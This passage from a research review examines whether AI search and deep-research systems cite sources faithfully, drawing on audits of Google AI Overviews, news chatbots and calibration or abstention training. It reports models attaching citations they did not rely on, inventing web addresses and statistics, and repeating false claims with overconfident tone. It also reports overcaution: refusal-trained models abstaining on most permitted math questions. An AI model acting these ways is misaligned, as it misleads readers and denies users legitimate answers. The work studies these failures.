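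Adding a phrase to a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based collections and for 2.9 percent on a collection of web pages. Without the phrase, the citation never moved. The lack of a control in the similar test therefore does not explain why Command R+ reached 57 percent there. The two tests used different models, prompts, phrases and ways of counting.

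The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another claim. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 percent with the phrase. Without the phrase, it is 100 percent because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. If only citations attached to the claim in question count, the rate is 10.6 to 19.7 percent.

#### What the test shows about reliance

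The test measures how a model places citations, not where its answer came from. A model might read the answer in the passage about Ledger but choose its citation by matching words, in which case it would cite the wrong passage without having answered from memory. Conversely, a model that answers from memory but always cites the best-supporting passage would pass, even though every citation was unfaithful.

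Some of the citations may have moved for a legitimate reason. The edited passage contains words from the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages has some reason to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the flagged cases by hand. Wallat and colleagues add that their test assumes the extra phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which researchers could confirm only by examining the model's internal states.

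A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited page and see whether the answer changes too, as in the experiments with edited passages described earlier. An answer that changes to match the edit shows that the model relied on the page, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken the edited page into account and still given its original answer.

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third moved them slightly more often on the web pages, at 5.9 percent compared with the original's 2.9 percent. The researchers supplied fixed passages, so the result may not hold when the agents run their own searches.

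### Citations in deep research reports

A deep research agent may summarise a page several times before a claim from it reaches the final report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and checked each citation in three steps: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A model judged the second and third. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

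| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to working, relevant pages, yet more than half of the checked claims lacked support. The study's design probably inflates that figure somewhat, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

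The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper lists. Success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

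#### Invented addresses

A link that fails to open may be invented, or the page may have been removed. To distinguish these cases, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not work and the archive had no copy of the page.

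One study tested ten systems from 2024 and 2025 on 100 research questions. It reports a total of 53,090 web addresses, though its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. Between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of each system's addresses failed to open, and between 3.0 and 13.3 percent had no archived copy either.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates of both addresses that did not open and addresses that were apparently invented. OpenAI's deep research agent had much lower rates, at 10.1 percent and 3.5 percent respectively. Together, the two agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied an average of 113 addresses per question, nearly three-quarters of the two agents' total, so the gap reflects that product more than deep research in general.

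In a second test, three models with ordinary search produced 168,021 web addresses in answer to experts' questions from 32 fields, and 8.2 percent of the addresses did not open. The rate was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On healthcare and medicine questions, Claude's rate was 17.4 percent.

The hallucination rates reported by Rao and colleagues could be too high or too low, although the researchers call them lower bounds. The archive misses many real pages, and if one of those later disappears, the method counts it as invented. But the researchers did not count pages that blocked their software, a few of which may not have existed.

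Invented web addresses are easier to fix than unsupported claims because software can test a link without understanding the page. When the three models from the second test had a tool to check their own links on 435 questions, the share of links that failed to open fell below 1 percent for each model. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

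#### Which stage introduces the error

Many deep research systems divide the work among several models. Searcher models find and summarise pages, researcher models turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

They began with each sentence in the final report that needed support from its citations but lacked it. A judge model checked whether the stage that wrote the sentence had received text that supported it and had carried over the citations. If either condition failed, they attributed the error to that stage. Otherwise, they repeated the check on the stage that had supplied the text. The table gives percentages.

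| System | Citation recall | Errors blamed on the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported claims, not citation mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7 | 84.7 | about 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | about 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100 | 95 |

The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent mostly lost or misplaced citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

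The method works backwards and stops at the first mistake, so it tends to attribute errors to the last stage. If the orchestrator drops a citation, the method does not check whether an earlier stage also distorted the claim. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each stage of AI-Q separately, they found mistakes in 70.8 percent of the researcher stage's sentences and 30.9 percent of the orchestrator's. Short extracts from single pages had problems only 3.8 percent of the time.

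They therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator these extracts in place of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. When they instead told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, recall rose to 69.6 percent and precision to 91.0 percent. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains in recall could be partly due to chance. The judge model is another source of error, since it agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

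#### Showing the writer more of each page

A model may also fail to support its claims because it has seen too little of the source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a four-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited reports on 63 research questions using a fixed collection of 1,062 papers. Showing it 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the supported share of cited claims from 0.45 to 0.58.

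When Chaganti supplied the papers that human experts had cited on each question, the share rose from 0.37 to 0.58. Support therefore seemed to depend more on how much text the model received than on whether it had the best sources. The first 400 characters of a paper cover little more than its title and the start of its abstract, so the gain may come from including the findings rather than from length itself.

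This does not conflict with the decline that Onweller and colleagues measured, because they let models search more, which can bring in more sources, while Chaganti showed the model more of each source.

Showing the model more text did little to help it cite the right papers, because the search found only 43 percent of the papers the experts had cited, and the model already cited more than nine-tenths of those. The combined score, which is support multiplied by the share of expert-cited papers in the report, rose only from 0.18 to 0.22.

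The share of claims counted as supported depended strongly on the confidence threshold set for the entailment model that checked them. With 1,500 characters per source, it was 67 percent at a threshold of 30 percent and 49 percent at a threshold of 70 percent. A second checker agreed with the first on 74.9 percent of 9,226 claims. Measured support rose with more text under both checkers, so the improvement is better established than the exact rate.

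Even in the best result, the cited sources did not support about 42 percent of cited claims. This figure excludes the 54 percent of sentences that had no citation. If each cited claim is one sentence, the cited sources supported about 27 percent of all sentences in these reports, although some uncited sentences may not have needed a source.

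## What audits of public AI search products have found

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers chose the documents, the prompt or both. In an audit, researchers question a finished product as a customer would and check its answers. This gives a better idea of how often the public encounters these failures. But auditors usually can't see which passages the model received, so they can only compare an answer with the pages it cites and with the facts.

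### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model generates from web pages. They appear above the ordinary search results, with links to their sources, and Google reports that more than two billion people see them. Two audits from 2026 checked whether the linked pages support the summaries and reported figures that seem incompatible.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April. An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 single claims, compared each with the cited pages, and found support for 89.0 percent. Another 7.0 percent of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages. One overview listed AXS as a seller of Coachella festival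 tickets, but no cited page mentioned AXS. For the remaining 4.1 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages contradicted each other. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the craft would loop around it without entering orbit.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and half were longer than 31 words. Google showed an AI overview for 96.4 percent of them. The linked pages supported 47.1 percent of the cited statements that could be checked, or an estimated 56.7 percent after a correction for the checker's known errors. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice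 to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the linked pages.

A further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, only about 40 percent of the assessable factual statements had a supporting link. Some overviews cited nothing, more often for high-risk questions (17.6 percent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 percent). Much of that difference came from long questions, since the rates for short ones were 7.5 and 4.3 percent.

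| | Trending searches, spring | Health questions, September |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews collected | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| What counts as one claim | A single fact | A whole paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages searched for support | Every page the overview cites | Only the pages linked from that paragraph or bullet point |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a general model | HallOumi-8B, a small model built for this task |
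| Agreement with people | 98 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Share supported | 89.0 percent | 47.1 percent, corrected to 56.7 |

### Why the figures differ

Suppose an overview about the ferry includes the sentence "The last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40 and carries bicycles free", with a link to the timetable. Further down, the overview links to the company's page about bicycles. Xu and colleagues would split the sentence into two claims, find each on a cited page and score both as supported. Agnoli and colleagues would compare the sentence with the timetable alone and score it as unsupported.

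Both methods are reasonable, but one tests whether the information appears anywhere in the eight or so pages an overview cites, while the other tests whether a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence will find it there. The larger unit can also work in an overview's favour, because Agnoli and colleagues counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were.

The methods also differ in what they count as a claim. Xu and colleagues told their model to leave out advice and instructions to the reader. This matters little for sports results, but a health answer may consist mostly of advice. Their count would exclude an instruction to keep a child awake, for example.

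#### The checker

HallOumi disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those it found no support where the people did. It recognised 76.1 percent of the supported statements, which is its sensitivity, and 90.9 percent of the unsupported ones, which is its specificity. A standard formula from medical screening uses these two rates to estimate the true share:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

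With the study's figures, this is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent, because the two rates were estimated from only 100 statements. The correction closes about 10 points of the 42-point gap between 47.1 and 89.0 percent, and even the top of the interval is about 20 points below 89.0.

The other checker may have been too generous. Xu and colleagues reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each of five types, and in only 40 of them had the checker found support for the claim. Both of its errors were among those 40, and both overstated the support. If 5 percent of all the claims for which it found support were actually unsupported, the total unsupported share would be about 15 percent instead of 11.

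#### Pages that the auditors could not read

Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14 percent of the citations, so a claim taken from a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that linked to them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 percent. Measured support was only 48.2 percent in the climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts, largely because the forecasts had changed before the researchers saved the pages.

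In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement if no readable page supported it and at least one linked page would not open. This removed 10.9 percent of all statements. If all of these were unsupported, the raw support rate would have been 38.8 percent instead of 47.1. Unreadable pages make the first audit's support rate too low and may make the health audit's too high, so they can't explain the gap between the two. Treating unreadable pages the same way in both audits might widen it.

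#### The questions

Agnoli and colleagues suspect that harder questions explain part of the difference, but their own data show only a modest effect. Support fell from 52.2 percent on the simplest questions to 46.3 percent on the most complex, and it was 49.9 percent on short, single questions. Health as a subject does not explain much on its own either, because Xu and colleagues found more support in health than in any other category, 94.8 percent, although from only 74 overviews.

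A third result suggests that the choice of questions may matter more than this. Agnoli and colleagues report that Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, used the same checker on a different set of overviews for an April 2026 article in *The New York Times* and found 67 percent of statements supported. That is 20 points above the raw figure for health questions and 22 points below Xu and colleagues' figure. The methods may also have differed in detail, and Google may have changed the product between spring and September.

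The stricter matching of each statement to its own link probably explains much of the remaining difference. Running both methods on the same overviews would mostly settle the question, and both teams have published their code and data.

### Credible sources, supported claims and true answers

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support are "largely independent", which would mean that Google could not fix unsupported claims by citing better websites. But they give no statistic for this, and their figures by subject suggest that the two are related. The five subjects with the most support (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) were all among the six with the most credible sources. These figures do not settle the question, because averages by subject may not reflect the pattern within individual overviews.

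Citing credible sources does not seem to guarantee that an answer is supported or accurate. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites that AI overviews cited scored an average of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of ordinary results, but one in nine claims in the overviews still lacked support. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when chatbots checked political claims, nearly 99 percent of the sources they cited had a good credibility rating, but the chatbots still struggled to judge the claims.

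The two Google audits also seem to disagree about source quality. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five search results and found that overviews cited slightly worse pages on four of six criteria. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited better pages than ordinary search, but this advantage disappeared when they too used only the top five results.

An overview's share of supported statements also had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer to each HealthBench question should and should not contain. Overviews without citations earned 40.4 percent of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2 percent. Gemini may have written many answers from parametric knowledge and attached links afterwards, but the audit cannot rule out other explanations,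 such as outdated web pages.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because about 89 percent of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, which citation checks cannot detect. Overviews with citations also had only about four checkable statements each, and the checker was imperfect. Both add noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The result does show that well-supported answers were no more complete. To learn whether supported sentences are more likely to be true than unsupported ones, researchers would have to grade the same sentences for both support and accuracy.

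A link is therefore almost no evidence that a claim is true. Opening it can show that the page makes the same claim, which is better evidence, but the page itself may be wrong. The errors can be serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews contained one. One was that monitoring blood levels every two weeks is enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better in emergencies, where 94.9 percent recommended care with the right urgency.

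### Counting whole answers

An answer that makes many claims can be likely to contain at least one error even when the error rate per claim is low. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 11.0 percent of claims lacked support, but 58.1 percent of overviews contained at least one such claim.

Wu, Wu and colleagues described SourceCheckup, an automatic tool for checking medical citations, in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and found that 50 to 90 percent of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the responses were not fully supported. Xu and colleagues quote the 50 to 90 percent range as a share of statements rather than responses, which makes their own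 figure of 11 percent look far better. The comparable figure for AI Overviews, 58.1 percent of responses, falls inside that range.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, also judged whole answers. In 2024 they tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools search collections of real cases and statutes, which should make them much less likely to invent a source, but they still hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, such as a real judgment in which the court decided something else. All the tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but less than the vendors had advertised. Current versions may have quite different error rates.

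### One-sided and overconfident answers

When a question has no single right answer, a response can mislead by omitting the other side. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this in August 2025 by running 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts on nine public search and deep research products.

An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the view implied in the question. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if its tone scored 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model did the scoring, and its tone scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of two human annotators. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

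| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
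| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

Perplexity's ordinary search did worst on tone, giving one-sided answers to more than 83 percent of the debate questions and sounding very confident in over 90 percent of its answers. Its deep research mode was overconfident only 5.6 percent of the time, but for GPT-5, deep research made almost no difference to overconfidence. One-sided answers were not always overconfident, since nearly all of Copilot's answers were one-sided but none sounded fully certain.

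The overconfidence measure covers only tone, so it doesn't assess calibration. The wording of the questions also encourages one-sided answers. For example, a product that responds to "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" with a list of reasons has answered what the user asked. A more careful product would mention that the premise is disputed, because someone who reads only the answer might otherwise think the matter is settled.

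Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give the citation accuracy of deep research products as 40 to 80 percent. The lower figure may be an error, because they report Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 percent in the text and 50.3 percent in the table. GPT-5 with ordinary search scored below that range, at 31.4 percent. A citation counts as accurate only if the source supports the statement, yet 58 percent of Perplexity's citations were accurate while 97.5 percent of its relevant statements had no support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or were concentrated on very few statements. The judge's decisions on support also correlated only 0.62 with human decisions. These problems make any single percentage less trustworthy than the large differences between products.

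### Questions about the news

News is a hard test for these products because the facts are recent and false versions circulate alongside them. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was feasible, since a Google search for each excerpt returned the article among the first three results. More than 60 percent of the chatbots' answers were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary news answers.

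The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem and 81 percent had some problem, according to Heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*.

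These numbers include faults other than factual errors, although they are often read as error rates. The most common fault was poor sourcing, which was a serious problem in 31 percent of answers. EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, which raised the average. The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC test earlier that year.

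The products have changed since, but the figures are still quoted. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited them in July 2026. Newer tests use different questions, so they do not show whether the products have improved. For example, in May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

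#### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods and more right answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has repeatedly tested leading chatbots by asking them about false claims spreading online and counting how often they repeat those claims. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the rate rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Rates differed widely between products, with Euronews (2025) reporting 10 percent for Claude and 46 percent for Perplexity.

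beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) notes that the chatbots in NewsGuard's report declined to answer 31 percent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, and responses that neither declined nor repeated it rose from 51 to 65 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to web access and to updates that made the chatbots respond to more prompts. False answers also rose as a share of the questions answered, from 26 to 35 percent, so the increase was larger than it would have been if the chatbots had answered every question at the 2024 error rate.

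NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a lower rate for January 2026, just over 28 percent. That round tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. Each round uses claims current at the time, so a change of a few points may be due more to the different claims than to changes in the chatbots.

Publishing a correction does not always stop models from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake images before and after it wrote about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both points.

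### Compared with search engines and people

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in comparing chatbots with search engines, which makes the chatbots' error rates easier to judge. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR then ran the same questions through four search engines.

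The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines' links. The AI summaries above the search results also corrected it in most cases, but they failed more often than the links. Google's summaries did better than Bing's, which usually failed to correct the story.

NPR's scoring favored the search engines. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not a reader would have clicked it. The chatbots still did better. But the test covers only one kind of question, and people seldom ask about such stories, as Google objected. Google also said that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

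Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the opening would have believed the story. NPR did not count this late caveat as a correction.

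Companies also fix the failures that auditors report to them. Google updated some of its answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. Rerunning the same questions could therefore show an improvement that does not extend to other questions.

Comparisons with people are rarer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, was making an informed guess when he told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers five chatbots gave to health questions were somewhat or highly problematic, but this alone does not show whether a patient would do better by reading websites. The audits of AI Overviews also lack a comparison with people.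 Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited pages with ordinary search results but did not test how well someone could answer the health questions from those results, and Xu and colleagues did not check how often human writers' citations fail the same test.

A human error rate would help people choose between a chatbot and the alternatives, but it would not make an unsupported claim acceptable. It would also not show how the errors appear to readers. Someone who reads several search results may notice that they disagree, whereas a summary can give one answer without showing the disagreement.

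### What readers do with citations

Links protect only readers who open them, and few do. In a study for the Pew Research Center, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) examined browsing records from March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on about 1 percent of visits and an ordinary result on 8 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits.

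Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others, which could explain part of that difference. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues report that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent in that experiment, and that users were no more satisfied.

People who choose to use a chatbot may check more often, or believe they do. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This does not conflict with the 1 percent figure, because it is a share of people rather than answers, and someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say they click through.

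Citations affect what people believe even when readers don't open them. The title of another survey article, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), suggests that readers judge an answer by the names of the publishers it cites. A familiar name is some evidence about the source, but it does not show that the source contains the claim.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, and made some of the citations random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

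## Methods that make a model hedge, decline or search again

### Withholding doubtful answers

The simplest way to make a system decline is to leave the model unchanged and withhold its least reliable answers. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The system withholds 30 of the answers, 22 of them wrong. Coverage falls to 70 percent, and selective accuracy rises to 52/70, or 74 percent, but users lose eight right answers. Withholding 30 answers at random would have left accuracy at about 60 percent, so the improvement comes entirely from selecting answers that are more likely to be wrong. Withholding these answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 36 percent (8/22) as much harm as a right answer does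 good.

Joren and colleagues combined two signals to decide which answers to withhold, a method they call selective generation. One is a label for whether the context is sufficient, here from a smaller and cheaper rater than Gemini. The other is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was correct. That would cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

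A logistic regression, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, weights the signals and combines them into one score. The system compares this score with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. Because this step is separate from the model, a developer can change the threshold for each use without retraining anything.

Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percent compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10 percent, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, when the system answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 percent on HotpotQA when the system answered about 70 percent of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it answered only 18.4 percent of questions correctly and the label's weight in the regression was zero.

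A system can also abstain before it generates an answer if even the best retrieved passage is too unlike the question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested this check with 300 questions on a Raspberry Pi. It was very good at detecting questions on subjects the documents did not cover, with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was only 0.68 for questions on a covered subject whose answer was missing, probably because related passages resemble the question even when they don't contain the answer.

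### Rewarding accurate confidence

A threshold on confidence works poorly if the model reports 95 percent for nearly everything. Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the reward used to train search agents. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the agent states. An earlier method subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

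- Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- Wrong answer: −q²

An answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong.

The weakness extends beyond that extreme. A model that is right with probability p, and reports p as its confidence, receives an average reward of p². Raising its chance of being right from 10 to 20 percent increases that average from 0.01 to 0.04, a gain of 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the usual reward. On hard questions, the model therefore has little incentive to find the answer rather than guess and report low confidence.

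Xuan and colleagues' version separates the two outcomes:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- Wrong answer: −β₂q²

Both β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

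| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy, percent | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy, percent | SimpleQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 43.1 | 0.528 | 34.8 | 0.610 |
| Plain Brier penalty | 22.3 | 0.091 | 21.2 | 0.027 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5 | 0.303 | 36.6 | 0.192 |

The plain penalty made the model very well calibrated, but the model lost about half of its correct answers on Natural Questions. With the same penalty, a larger model kept its accuracy on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 40.7 to 24.4 percent. Separated rewards cut ECE by 68 percent, from 0.610 to 0.192, the largest relative reduction in the study.

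The agents were trained on an offline copy of Wikipedia. When Xuan and colleagues switched them to live web search, the agents were still better calibrated than ordinary search agents, with accuracy within a point of theirs. The experiments cover only small models and short answers. The training teaches a model to report its confidence as a number but not to abstain, so a developer still has to decide what to do with an answer given at 40 percent confidence.

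#### Training on noisy passages

Liu and colleagues designed NOVA around the kinds of unhelpful passage that inflated confidence in their earlier tests. It has three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, answer from parametric knowledge.
- If some passages are irrelevant, ignore them.
- If no passage helps, answer from parametric knowledge.

To create training examples, researchers gave a model questions with mixtures of good, false and irrelevant passages. The model judged each passage and the group as a whole, then gave an answer and its confidence. The researchers sampled many responses and kept only those that judged the passages correctly, applied the rules, and had confidence close to the outcome. They fine-tuned the model on the roughly 2,000 examples that remained.

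Across four open models and four sets of questions, average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, brought it down to about 0.35. Training only on the answers and confidence figures, without the judgements of the passages, produced no average improvement, so models seem to need practice in assessing the evidence as well as examples of good confidence figures. With passages from a real search engine, average ECE fell by 39 percent, so the improvement is not limited to the invented passages.

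Even so, the remaining gap of about 30 points is too large for a user to trust the stated confidence. The first rule is also questionable. When the ferry company and the tourist office disagree, a model following it would give the time it learned in training, which may be older than both pages. A system that compares dates and sources could do better. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule is meant to lower confidence and may not correct the answer.

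### Training a model to abstain

Refusal training teaches a model directly to abstain. In a common form, R-Tuning, developers find the questions a model gets wrong, replace the answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. The model can learn to use the phrase far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a model this way on factual questions and then gave it school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3 percent of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0 percent before training to 2.4 percent.

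Distractors make this over-refusal worse. Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of training for Qwen 2.5 7B. R-Tuning used questions without passages. A second method added distractors to the training questions and kept the right answer as the target whenever the model could already answer on its own. A third included both good passages and distractors, and always trained the model to answer. In the table, a response is good if it is a right answer or a justified refusal. All figures are percentages except the Brier score, where lower is better.

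| Training | Ten distractors: refused, among questions it could answer alone | Ten distractors: good responses | Ten distractors: Brier score | One good passage and nine distractors: good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.0 | 0.325 | 86.3 |
| R-Tuning | 67.8 | 45.7 | 0.408 | 83.0 |
| With distractors | 27.0 | 62.0 | 0.216 | 78.7 |
| With both, always answer | 0 | 43.0 | 0.189 | 82.0 |

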